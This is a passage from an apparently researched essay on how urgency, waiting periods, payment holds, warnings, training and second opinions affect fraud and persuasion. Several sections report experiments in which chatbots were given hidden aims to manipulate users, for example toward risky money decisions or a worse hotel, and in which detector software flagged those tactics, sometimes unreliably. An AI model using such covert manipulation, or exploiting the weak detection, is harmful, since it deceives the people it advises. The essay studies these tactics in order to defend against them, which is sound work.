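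These click rates also measure only how many people take the first step, which for June was staying on the phone. A click may lead to a page that asks for a password, and many people stop there without losing money.

### Changing the urgency and nothing else

Francia and colleagues let GPT-4o use urgency in any of its emails, so their results can't isolate the effect of urgency. To find out whether it works, researchers need to compare copies of the same message with and without urgency.

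*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier studies of fake phishing emails, most of them experiments. In the most informative, from 2014, Ryan Wright and colleagues sent 2,624 students versions of an email asking for their passwords, with different combinations of six influence techniques. Scarcity made students more likely to comply, appealing to liking increased compliance more, and authority reduced it. This is good evidence that pressure similar to a deadline can make a fraudulent message more effective, but scarcity covers more than deadlines, and people give up a password more easily than their savings.

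The evidence on fear is weaker. In 2017, Sanjay Goel and colleagues reported that 37.3% of recipients clicked on an email threatening students' course registration, compared with an average of 13.3% across the experiment's eight emails. The threat may have worked because it frightened students, or because registration mattered more to them than the subjects of the other emails. Describing the same matter as a loss instead of a gain had mixed effects. In a 2024 experiment with 474 students, an email's level of emotional arousal had no significant effect on clicks, while a pleasant tone increased them. This only partly fits Kircanski's finding that both pleasant and unpleasant arousal made people more willing to buy.

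Larger studies that compare different emails find more clicks on urgent ones. One study of nine emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a British public body found that authority had an even stronger effect than urgency. In *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025), average susceptibility was 0.695 for emails with urgency and 0.529 for those without. But urgent emails usually also differ in subject and supposed sender, so we can't attribute these gaps to urgency alone.

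The victim's workload may matter as much as the message. In a study of 133 university finance staff, also in Hydari's summary, those in teams under more time pressure were more likely to fall for simulated phishing emails. June was also preoccupied with work when the call came. A fraudster who contacts enough people will reach some who are already in a hurry.

### Why complaints can't show that urgency caused a loss

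The usual explanation for these frauds is that panic stops victims from thinking. *AI is supercharging money scams*, a Samoa News article by a finance professor, argues that fraudsters create panic because nobody plans a major financial decision in that state. The panic explanation is plausible and has some support from laboratory evidence on haste, but victims' complaints can't confirm it.

Suppose fraudsters make 100,000 calls and hurry the person in 90,000 of them. If 1% of people fall for either kind of call, there will be 900 hurried victims and 100 unhurried ones. Urgency will appear in 90% of complaints, although it made no difference. If unhurried calls worked twice as well, there would be 200 unhurried victims, and urgency would still appear in 82% of complaints.

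To measure the effect of urgency, someone would need to know how many urgent and non-urgent calls failed, but people seldom report calls they hung up on. Even a full record of calls would not be enough, because fraudsters choose whom to hurry. They may put more pressure on people who hesitate, just as an AI persuader may use fear only on people who resist. The FBI also has no label for urgency, though it labels complaints that mention AI, cryptocurrency or crimes against children.

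### Frauds that take months

The costliest fraud in the FBI's data, fake cryptocurrency investment, develops slowly. Criminals get to know victims through messages or a dating app, then introduce them to a group of supposed investment experts. The victims put money into a fake trading platform, which shows growing profits to encourage them to invest more. When they try to withdraw their money, the criminals demand taxes and fees. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion this way in 2025, about nine times their losses to people posing as government officials.

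A victim can therefore lose a lot of money without being rushed. Urgency may still matter within a slow fraud, for example when the criminals demand the final fees, but by then the victim may have already handed over most of her money. The larger losses in slow frauds also don't show that patience works better on any given person, because the criminals may choose richer victims for these frauds, and a victim who pays many times can lose more than one who pays once.

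The accumulation model explains how both kinds of fraud can work. A hurried victim decides on too little evidence, while the victim of a slow fraud may carefully weigh plenty of evidence that the criminals have made up. In the earlier example, a careful saver accepted a good-looking offer 88% of the time and a hurried saver only 73%, so a fraudster who can keep producing convincing evidence has no reason to rush the victim.

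AI could benefit long-running frauds more than quick ones, because months of friendly conversation take a lot of labour. According to the FBI, investment fraudsters already use AI to hold thousands of conversations that each look unique to the victim. Investment fraud makes up 71% of AI-related losses, compared with 41% of all losses. This difference is consistent with AI reducing the labour needed for long-running fraud, although complaints about fake AI trading products could also explain it.

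June had a few hours and the victim of an investment fraud has months, but both depend on information from the criminals. Another month of watching invented profits grow would only make the investment fraud more convincing, whereas a call to a number the victim already had could expose either fraud.

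## Waiting before deciding

A delay can help the saver because her fear may subside, she can look up the product and the sender, she can ask her brother, and the chatbot may lose touch with her. Her fear can subside without any effort from her, but this can take a while. In Pabst's experiment, cortisol peaked 28 minutes after the stress began, so a saver who waits 15 minutes may be no calmer than when she started waiting.

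Kirchler and colleagues found that a forced 20-second wait reduced some errors. Most experiments on longer waits come from bargaining research and are about anger instead of fear.

### Sleeping on an unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum such as €10, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, but *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that hardly anyone accepts much less than 20%. Anger seems to explain some of these refusals, so researchers have tested whether people are more likely to accept low offers after time to calm down.

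*Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010) reports an experiment in which 168 students in Maastricht played the game once. Some responders answered as soon as they saw the offer, while others first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. The wait raised acceptance of €1 offers from 0% to 66%, and of €2 offers from 16% to 75%. The questionnaire's topic (favourite colours, puzzles or social justice) made no clear difference.

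Those effects are very large, but each group had only 42 responders, and few of them received such low offers. Espinosa and Kovářík (2015), in *Prosocial behavior and gender*, reanalysed a larger set of Grimm and Mengel's data and found that the delay raised acceptance of all offers from 73.8% to 89.4%. The increase appeared only among men, but just 45 of the 216 people were women, so this is weak evidence that women respond differently.

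A much longer wait had a smaller effect. In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) ran the game online with 1,250 people. Proposers could offer the responder only an equal split or 2 out of 10. Responders answered, then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later. The researchers paid some people in cash and others in lottery tickets, each worth €1 on average, with prizes of €500.

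| Refused the 8–2 split | First answer | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cash (94 people) | 42.6% | 39.4% |
| Lottery tickets (112 people) | 27.7% | 20.5% |

The evidence is thin for Oechssler and colleagues' conclusion that cooling off works when the stakes seem high. In the lottery group, 11 people switched from refusing to accepting and three switched the other way. In the cash group, nine switched to accepting and six to refusing. The lottery result is statistically significant only on a test that looks for a change in one direction.

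The 24-hour wait may have had less effect than the ten-minute one because people had already answered and wanted to stay consistent. But refusals also fell in a version of Grimm and Mengel's experiment in which people answered at once and could change their answer after the questionnaire.

Other results are mixed. *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate* (Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues, 2014) counts eight earlier studies of time limits or delays in the ultimatum game, some of which found more acceptance after a delay and some no effect. The paper also notes that asking people to reconsider may suggest to them that they should change their answer. In its own experiment, 204 students had to wait between 1 and 15 seconds before answering. Longer waits did not make them more willing to accept very unfair offers, and made them slightly less willing to accept mildly unfair ones. *The effects of time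 delay in reciprocity games* (Neo, Yu and colleagues, 2013) found fewer refusals after a delay in the ultimatum game but no effect in an investment game. People also felt more satisfied after the delay, but more satisfied people were more likely to refuse, so calmer feelings don't easily explain the drop in refusals.

When delay had an effect in these longer experiments, it led people to accept poor offers. Responders earned money by accepting, but proposers gained more. In Grimm and Mengel's data, the most profitable offer for proposers was €5 when responders answered at once and €1 when they had to wait. They note that public administrations sometimes announce bad news on Friday afternoons, when nobody can react until Monday.

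An angry person's first reaction is to refuse, whereas a frightened saver's may be to accept. If waiting weakens first reactions in general, it should make the saver more likely to refuse, but bargaining experiments can't confirm that. They also suggest that she may not wait unless someone makes her. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which few responders delayed their answers when given the choice.

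### Agreeing later or cancelling afterwards

A law can make the buyer wait before she agrees, or let her agree at once and cancel later. Both give her time to think, but they differ in what happens if she does nothing. Suppose 100 customers say yes to the bank's product today. A week later, 50 still definitely want it, 10 definitely don't, and 40 haven't thought about it again. With a right to cancel, the bank keeps 90 sales. If it has to wait a week and then get each customer's agreement, it makes 50. The waiting rule protects more people if the product is bad, but it also means more people miss out if the product is good.

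An Australian experiment suggests that this kind of inertia is common. In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison reports that people with a cooling-off period, the time in which a buyer may cancel without giving a reason, did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. Harrison and a colleague tested 759 people in an online survey, which is very different from a salesman's visit to the home. The article mentions as possible reasons that people value things more once they own them, prefer to leave things as they are, and like to act consistently with what they have already done.

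Britain has required a wait before agreement in a real market, the sale of guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance by car dealers. This insurance covers the difference between what a written-off car cost and what ordinary insurance pays. It was poor value, with only £10 of every £100 in premiums going to claims. Since September 2015, dealers have had to give customers written information and then wait two clear days before completing the sale. A customer can shorten the wait by contacting the dealer to complete the sale the day after hearing about the insurance.

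*An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018) estimated that dealers sold 16% to 23% fewer policies than they would have without the new rules. The share of customers who shopped around more than doubled, but policies bought separately from the car rose only from 6% to 8% of all sales. Most of the lost sales therefore seem to come from people who decided against the insurance rather than people who found it cheaper elsewhere.

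This is the best evidence here that a wait changes what people buy, though Brauner and colleagues worked for the regulator that made the rules. They could not separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the information, because both requirements began together. The regulator had expected sales to fall by up to 32.5%. Even so, the estimated benefit to consumers was £26 million to £28 million a year, compared with an ongoing cost to firms of about £1 million.

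### Cancellation rights in Europe and the United States

The European Union gives consumers 14 days to cancel most purchases they make online, by phone or at home. For goods, the period starts on delivery. If the seller doesn't mention this right, the buyer gets up to 12 more months. Exceptions include custom-made goods, hotel bookings for fixed dates and investments whose price moves with the market. Since June 2026, sellers have also had to provide a cancellation button for contracts made on a website or app. A saver in the EU could therefore usually cancel the bank's protection plan, even if she had agreed to it within 15 minutes.

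Americans have no general right to cancel a purchase. According to FindLaw, a signed sale normally binds the buyer. The Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel some face-to-face sales. It covers purchases of at least $25 at the buyer's home and $130 at temporary locations such as trade shows, according to the consumer columnist Elisabeth Leamy. It does not cover sales made entirely online or by phone. A separate federal law gives people three business days to cancel many loans secured on their home, though not the mortgage they used to buy it. State laws add rights for particular products, such as gym memberships and dance lessons.

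Many American shoppers wrongly assume that they have a legal right to return what they buy, according to Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024). The mistake is understandable, since many shops accept returns voluntarily, but it could make a hurried buyer less careful.

### Why so few people cancel

American legislators introduced these cancellation rights to discourage high-pressure selling as well as to protect people subjected to it. Senator Frank Moss argued in 1971 that pressure tactics would become pointless if the purchase also had to make sense to the buyer after reflection. This deterrent works only if enough people cancel to make pressure unprofitable.

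*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) surveyed American businesses that had to offer a right to cancel. Of those that gave customers only a written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also told customers in person. Only five businesses lost more than 10% of their customers to cancellations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014). More than four fifths of the businesses that answered a question about cost said the right had cost them little or nothing.

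The survey doesn't prove that telling customers aloud about their right to cancel leads them to cancel, because businesses chose whether to mention it, and those that did may differ in other ways. Few cancellations could also mean that most customers are satisfied, or that the law has already driven away the worst sellers. Sovern doubts that cancellation rights do much good. One reason he gives is that buyers often discover the problem too late. They may regret a price within three days, but a contractor's bad work takes longer to discover.

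Sellers may even use the cooling-off right to help them close a sale. In The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016), Harrison calls this a conscious tactic that companies include in sales training. A salesman can tell a hesitant customer that she has ten days to change her mind, knowing that she probably won't once she has signed. The saver's chatbot could truthfully say the same, and it would sound like a reason not to worry about the 15 minutes.

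### Payment holds

A right to cancel is useless against a thief, who won't give the money back. A payment hold, in which the bank delays a transfer before the money leaves, can help. It gives the bank time to contact the customer, and the customer time to hear from someone other than the criminals. June's bank, DBS, interrupted her transfers in a similar way by calling her.

British banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, they have been allowed to wait until the end of the fourth business day if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay, and must cover any interest or charges it causes.

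The effect of this power is hard to measure because in the same month Britain began requiring banks to refund most victims of transfer fraud, up to £85,000 each, which gave banks another new reason to stop suspicious payments. Losses to this kind of fraud were about 12% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to the industry body UK Finance, although the number of cases fell. Losses might have risen further without holds, so the increase doesn't show that holds fail.

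Singapore has gone further, partly because some victims insist on paying even after their bank warns them. Since July 2025, police who reasonably believe someone is about to send money to a scammer have been able to order banks to restrict that person's transactions for 30 days at a time. In October 2025, major banks also began holding or rejecting transfers for 24 hours when a customer with at least S$50,000 in an account tries to move more than half of it within a day. June had moved roughly 40% of her money when DBS called, so if it all came from one account, this rule would not yet have stopped her. Reported scam losses fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025, before either measure began, so a later fall would not be clear evidence that the measures work.

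Australian banks agreed in 2023 to use more warnings and payment delays, and some now hold certain first-time payments for up to a day. Reported scam losses fell by about 26% in 2024, but banks, phone companies and the government were introducing several other measures at the time, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from delays. A law passed in 2025 creates duties for banks, phone companies and online platforms to prevent and disrupt scams.

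Holds also inconvenience honest customers. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's software flags 70% of the fraudulent payments and 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million payments, the bank would hold 70 fraudulent ones and about 1,000 genuine ones, or about 14 genuine payments for each fraudulent one. That may be worthwhile if the frauds are large, but less so if the delayed payments include a deposit on a house.

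### When waiting pays

Whether to wait depends on what the saver might discover and what she might lose by missing the deadline. Let q be the chance that the offer is bad, d the chance that waiting reveals this, and L what she would lose by accepting a bad offer. Let e be the chance that a good offer really expires while she waits, and G what she would gain from it. Waiting is better than accepting at once if

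q × d × L > (1 − q) × e × G

The left side is the average loss she avoids by waiting, and the right side is the average gain she gives up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the offer is bad, a 50% chance that waiting would reveal a bad offer, and a $5,000 loss if she accepts one. A good offer would earn her $300 and has a 20% chance of expiring while she waits. Waiting then saves her $250 and costs her $54 on average. With the other figures unchanged, waiting would still be worthwhile if the chance of a bad offer were only 2.4%. A 15-minute limit may also be evidence that the offer is bad, which would raise q and strengthen the case for waiting.

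But the rule leaves out the saver's option to refuse. With these figures, accepting at once loses her $230 on average. The table shows what happens if she waits, then accepts only if the offer is still open and she has found nothing wrong. It assumes that bad offers stay open and uses illustrative values of d.

| What she does | Chance of exposing a bad offer (d) | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts at once | – | −$230 |
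| Waits, talking only to the chatbot | 5% | −$259 |
| Waits and searches online | 50% | −$34 |
| Waits and calls the bank | 90% | +$166 |
| Refuses | – | $0 |

Searching online is much better than accepting at once but slightly worse than refusing. Waiting is the best choice only if it has at least a 57% chance of exposing a bad offer. So if she can't check an offer like this properly, she should turn it down.

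Under the rule, accepting at once is better when little is at stake. Suppose a shop cuts a $40 pair of headphones to $30 for one day. If there is a 10% chance that they are worthless, a 50% chance that waiting would reveal this if so, and an 80% chance that the discount really ends, waiting saves $1.50 on average and costs $7.20. A right to cancel can also reduce L, but only to the extent that the buyer would use it. If she would cancel only one in ten bad $5,000 purchases, L falls from $5,000 to $4,500.

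In a true emergency, acting at once is better than waiting, even when the stakes are high. Suppose a warning has a 90% chance of being genuine. If it is, acting now would save the saver's $10,000, and there is a 50% chance that thieves will take the money if she waits until tomorrow. With the other figures unchanged, waiting a day would save her an average of $250 but cost her an average of $4,500.

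But she could make a five-minute call to her bank instead of waiting a day. If the call has a 90% chance of exposing a false warning and only a 1% chance of letting real thieves get away with the money, on average it saves her $450 and costs her $90. She may even be able to protect herself before she phones the bank, by freezing the account through the bank's own app. Freezing it does her little harm if the warning is false, whereas moving the money to an account that the caller names could lose her all of it.

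### Waiting with the same persuader

The wait in the table's second row is worse than accepting at once because the saver risks losing a good offer and learns almost nothing. June also learned nothing useful in her hours on the phone with the fraudsters. Talking to the persuader can also make a bad offer look safer, so the saver may do the calculation correctly but use a value of q that is far too low.

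A customer who leaves the conversation stops hearing new arguments, but the ones she has already heard may still influence her. Asif and colleagues reported that some of the effect persisted after a week, so waiting overnight may not be enough if she doesn't check any of the claims. The persuader may also contact her again while she waits. A salesman has to decide whether a hesitant customer is worth another call, but a chatbot can send a reminder every morning at almost no cost, and each reminder can answer the doubt she mentioned the day before.

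## Warnings, second opinions and rules set in advance

Waiting helps the saver only if she uses the time to learn something, which is hard while a chatbot is pressing her. Other safeguards differ in how much they require of her at that moment. She only has to read an on-screen warning, but training works if she remembers the lesson and notices that it applies. She has to break off the conversation to get a second opinion, and she has to refuse to make an exception to a rule set in advance, even when the chatbot gives a plausible reason for one.

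### Warnings during the conversation

The largest effect comes from software that points out an AI's tactics as it uses them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask an AI for advice on a topic they picked from a short list. The AI, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Everyone sent it seven to ten messages.

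After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of these people saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Anyone who clicked on the reply saw the relevant words highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might affect them, and the hidden aim it might serve.

Before and after the conversation, people rated how true a statement was from 0 to 100. Higher ratings were closer to the AI's aim. The ratings of people without the software moved an average of 15.3 points toward that aim, from about 37 to 53. The ratings of people with it moved 3.3 points, from about 36 to 39, which is 78% less. The true difference between the groups' shifts is probably between 8 and 16 points.

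Smith and colleagues measured beliefs but not behaviour. People who saw the warnings were less inclined to act on the advice, by about half a standard deviation, but the study did not require anyone to act on it. After reading that the chatbot could be manipulative, some may also have been reluctant to admit that it had swayed them. Many carried on as before, with 40% of their messages showing no resistance and fewer than 5% challenging the AI's motives.

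### Detecting the tactics

In this experiment, the AI chose its tactic before writing each reply, and the software read that plan instead of having to detect the tactic. A bank that wanted to pressure the saver would be unlikely to share its chatbot's plans with her. Smith and colleagues also tried having a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, but it agreed with two researchers barely more often than chance. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% therefore shows what warnings might achieve if software could reliably detect the tactics.

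*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings based on the text of a chatbot's replies. In the study, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a scripted chatbot. The chatbot used one of five manipulative moves, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand, in 10 of its 28 replies. A separate model read each reply, and when it detected one of these moves, a cartoon dog barked and a question prompted the user to think again.

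People who could dismiss these warnings followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% of people who had no warnings. The clearest case was a choice between two hotels, where the chatbot favoured the one with worse ratings and a higher price. Half of the people without warnings chose it, but only 13% of those with warnings did. These choices were hypothetical, though they are closer to behaviour than ratings of belief. Following fewer recommendations isn't always better, since a suggestion that comes with a compliment may still be good.

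Another group had to type an answer to each warning before they could continue. They followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not reliably different from the rate in either of the other groups. With only 30 people in each group, this doesn't show that typing made the warnings less useful, but there is no sign that it helped. People also seldom recognised the manipulation. They could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the ten. A warning may make people more careful without making them better at spotting manipulation.

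### What false alarms would cost

Judged against the script, the software wrongly flagged about four of the 18 ordinary replies for each person with dismissible warnings, and missed about one of the ten manipulative ones. At that false-alarm rate, an honest adviser would set off about six warnings in a conversation of 28 replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review research that found people get used to repeated warnings and start to ignore them.

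False alarms could also put people off good advice. Neither experiment measured this effect, because neither included an honest adviser, but Greubel's experiment with the two funds allows a rough estimate. Suppose a warning halves the neutral chatbot's influence, which was about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and 29 when it promoted the worse one. People would then lose 12 points of benefit from a good adviser and avoid 15 points of harm from a bad one. Showing the warning to everyone would improve choices on average only if the chatbot promoted the worse fund more than about 45% of the time. If the warning appeared mainly with bad advisers, it would be worth having even if bad advisers were rare.

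### Why a sponsorship label did so little

Labelling sponsored books made little difference in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where readers lost nothing by ignoring the label. Smith's participants, in contrast, learned that the advice might serve an aim that would harm them. Smith's software also highlighted the words meant to sway them, whereas the label did not explain the sales talk. A reader could see that a book was sponsored and still believe the chatbot's doubts about all the others.

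However, an experiment with a much simpler warning suggests that explaining the tactics may not be essential. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The paragraph described no particular tactics, but reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect.

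Smith's software also began with a plain notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and that notice may account for much of the software's effect. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags and explanations together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. "Manipulative" is also a much stronger word than "sponsored", which shoppers see every day.

The warning reduced the change by 48%, but this was only about two points on a 100-point scale because the change was small to begin with. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly, which is encouraging, but Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also made people resist an AI that was giving them accurate information.

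None of these experiments put people under a deadline, and warnings may do less for someone who is frightened. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) reports a test of about 60 people in a staged phone scam. A single warning made them only slightly more suspicious (d = 0.25), a difference that could be due to chance. The test was too small to show that such warnings fail. Still, a fraudster who stays on the line can explain a warning away, perhaps by saying the criminals have got into the bank's alert system.

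### Training people beforehand

Training might prepare the saver before anyone contacts her. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a 15-minute phone game with 3,000 people in India. Players worked through invented scams, and after each one the game explained its tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear. Other people watched awareness videos and read safety tips, or played an unrelated game. Everyone then judged five scams and five genuine offers.

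The scam game moderately improved people's ability to recognise scams, and it helped more than the videos and tips did. The improvement was still there 21 days later. Right after the training, people were also more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards, but this had worn off by the follow-up. The researchers contacted only the two trained groups again, so they can't rule out that people did better at the follow-up simply because they had taken the test before.

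*Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2022) tested short lessons about investment fraud on American adults. Some participants saw a video or text and others saw nothing, and then they all considered three investments, two of which showed signs of fraud. The lesson made people less susceptible to the fraudulent investments without making them less willing to invest in general. The effect lasted at least three months, but only among people who received a reminder. There was some evidence that the lesson mostly helped people who already knew a lot about finance, who may not be the ones who need it most.

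The effects of more specific training may fade faster. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes an earlier trial in which researchers warned people either about the fraud they would later face or about a different one. Both warnings helped. The warning about the same fraud led more people to refuse outright, but its effect seemed to weaken over time, while the other warning's effect did not.

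Some training only makes people more suspicious. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), younger and older adults judged real and fraudulent emails before and after training. Afterwards they called more emails scams but were no better at telling the two apart. Suppose someone flags 60% of scams and 30% of honest emails before training, and 70% and 40% afterwards. By the usual statistical measure, her ability to tell them apart hasn't changed. If one email in 100 is a scam, then out of 10,000 emails she will flag ten more scams and 990 more honest emails. That might be worthwhile if each scam would cost her thousands of dollars and she can easily check the emails she flags, but not if she deletes them.

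Research on misinformation gives less reason to worry that teaching people about manipulation will make them too distrustful. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that such teaching helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. But in five other experiments they cite, people who had learned to recognise emotional manipulation were no better at judging what was true unless they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

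### Training at work

The largest trials took place in workplaces, where researchers can send staff fake phishing emails and count who falls for them. The results are mostly disappointing. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten such emails to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who had recently finished their annual security training did no better than those who had taken it long before. Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that training cut the rate at which people fell for the emails by only 1.7%.

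An earlier trial found signs of harm. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the employees saw a voluntary training page whenever they fell for a fake email. In that group, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Perhaps the page reassured some people that the company was looking after security for them.

The lesson may matter less than the reminder that comes with it. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) compared training employees after a mistake with only sending them an email meant to deter another. The two worked about equally well, so the content of the training seemed to add nothing. This fits Burke's finding that the effect of a fraud lesson lasted only with a reminder. The value of reminders may also explain why warnings during a conversation work comparatively well.

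Frequent practice looks better, though the evidence is weaker. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), the share of staff who fell for simulated phishing dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year, but other things may also have changed over that time. The lowest figure, 2.8%, came in August, when about a quarter of the staff were on leave in any given week. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful attacks, so a company may gain most by training people as they arrive.

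### Asking another AI

The saver could paste the bank's offer into a different chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. This should help when the offer is genuine but poor, because the model behind Greubel's misleading adviser was nearly always right about the funds when nobody had told it to take sides.

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial of a similar kind of help, run by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company. In the trial, 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered questions designed to trigger common biases. Some had no chatbot, some could consult one, and others had to send it at least one message before answering. The table compares people who had no chatbot with those who had to use one. Each figure is the gap between the answers to two versions of a question. The answers should have been the same, so a smaller gap means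 less bias.

| Bias | No chatbot | Had to use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a worse meeting room because of money already spent | 29 points | 16 points |
| Abandoning the better route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Letting a random number influence an estimate of daily US births | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

The chatbot made a fourth bias, the decoy effect, worse. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that also included the print edition. Half of them also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for the same high price. The decoy offers less than the expensive subscription for the same money, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. It didn't push people without a chatbot toward the expensive subscription, but it did push people who had to use one. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot correctly warned that the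 decoy pushes people toward the expensive subscription, and then recommended that subscription as the logical choice.

The benefit also depended on people using the chatbot. People who were free to ignore it improved less on the route question and showed no clear improvement on the meeting room question. When the researchers took the chatbot away and asked similar questions, people who had used it did no better than those who hadn't. So a saver would need to consult a chatbot each time, and she might not think of it with 15 minutes left.

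Some caution is needed because 30% of the people who had to use the chatbot dropped out, compared with 6% of those without one, and the people who stayed may have been more patient. The choices were also imaginary, and nobody was trying to mislead the chatbot. If the saver tells it that her bank has called about a theft, it may treat the call as genuine and advise her about the theft instead of whether the caller is really her bank.

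### When several AIs agree

People who ask several chatbots instead of one can be too easily convinced when the chatbots agree. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people in Japan predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, then made a final prediction. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

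Three AIs gave better results than one on two of the three tasks, and five were no better than three. For panels of three, the table shows how often people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the majority was wrong.

| Task | Gave in: all three agree | Gave in: one dissents | Stayed right: all three agree | Stayed right: one dissents |
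|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a correct answer. But it also made them more likely to reject a majority that was right, so their final answers were no more accurate overall. The researchers didn't choose when the AIs would agree, so agreement may have been more common on easier questions, where following the panel was often sensible.

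Agreement among advisers is stronger evidence when the advisers are independent. Suppose three AIs are each right 70% of the time on a question with two equally likely answers. If their errors are unrelated, they are right 93% of the time when all three agree. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, they are still right only 70% of the time. Chatbots from different companies probably fall somewhere in between, since they learn from much of the same text. A seller who provides all three AIs can make them agree on anything, just as June's caller provided the officials who confirmed his story.

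### Asking a person

A friend hasn't spent ten minutes listening to the persuader and isn't afraid of losing her own money, though she may know less about savings products than a chatbot does. She may also ask an obvious question, such as why a bank would need its customer to move her own money to safety. Bank staff, unlike a friend, can check whether anyone has attacked the account. The call from DBS stopped June's transfers in this way, but one case can't show how often such calls succeed.

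Independence also matters when the second opinion comes from a person. A clerk at the bank can confirm that its offer is genuine, but may have a reason to recommend it even if it is overpriced. She would do better to ask her brother about the price and the bank about the theft. If a caller tells her not to speak to either, that is good evidence of fraud, because a real bank loses nothing when a customer checks.

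### Rules for an employee under pressure

A rule lets people decide before they are under pressure. Suppose a company's AI assistant tells an employee in the accounts department that a supplier has changed its bank details and will cancel a delivery unless she approves a $48,000 payment within ten minutes. The assistant could mislead her unintentionally by relaying a fraudster's email. Her company could have set four rules in advance.

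| Rule | What she has to do under pressure | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Call the supplier on a number already on file | Make one phone call | The supplier is genuine but the deal is bad |
| Form her own view before reading the AI's advice | Compare the request with her notes | The AI talks her out of her view |
| Pay no more than $5,000 a day without further approval | Nothing, if the bank's software enforces it | The loss is below the limit |
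| Get a colleague's approval | Wait for the colleague | The colleague relies on the same message |

The experiments described so far support only one of these, forming a view first, and that support is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which making people commit to an answer before seeing an AI's recommendation, or otherwise interrupting them, reduced blind reliance on the AI more reliably than explanations did. But they also cite a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent, in which three measures of this kind failed. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all answered first, but most still gave in to a unanimous panel. Smith's participants also rated their beliefs beforehand, and the beliefs of those who got no warning still moved 15 points. A prior judgement is probably most useful as a written record. If the employee has noted that this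 supplier is due $12,000 in March, a request for $48,000 will look odd however well the AI explains it.

The case for the other three rules rests on reasoning, which is strongest for the phone call. Calling the number in the company's own records works however convincing the message or voice is, because the fraudster doesn't control that number, whereas a number given in the request may be the fraudster's. Even if only one such request in 200 is fraudulent, paying $48,000 without checking costs the company an average of $240 per request, far more than five minutes of an employee's time.

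A spending limit reduces the losses from mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them. It should apply to the day's total, because a fraudster could get around a limit on single payments by asking for ten payments of $4,800.

Requiring a colleague to approve an employee's payment helps only if the colleague really checks it. Suppose each of them, checking alone, would wrongly approve 20% of fraudulent payments. If they check independently, 4% get through, but if the colleague simply trusts the employee half the time, 12% do. The colleague should therefore look at the invoice and the supplier's file before reading the AI's summary, so that one misleading message doesn't persuade them both. A second check also delays honest business. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of genuine payments, two independent checks will delay almost 10%.

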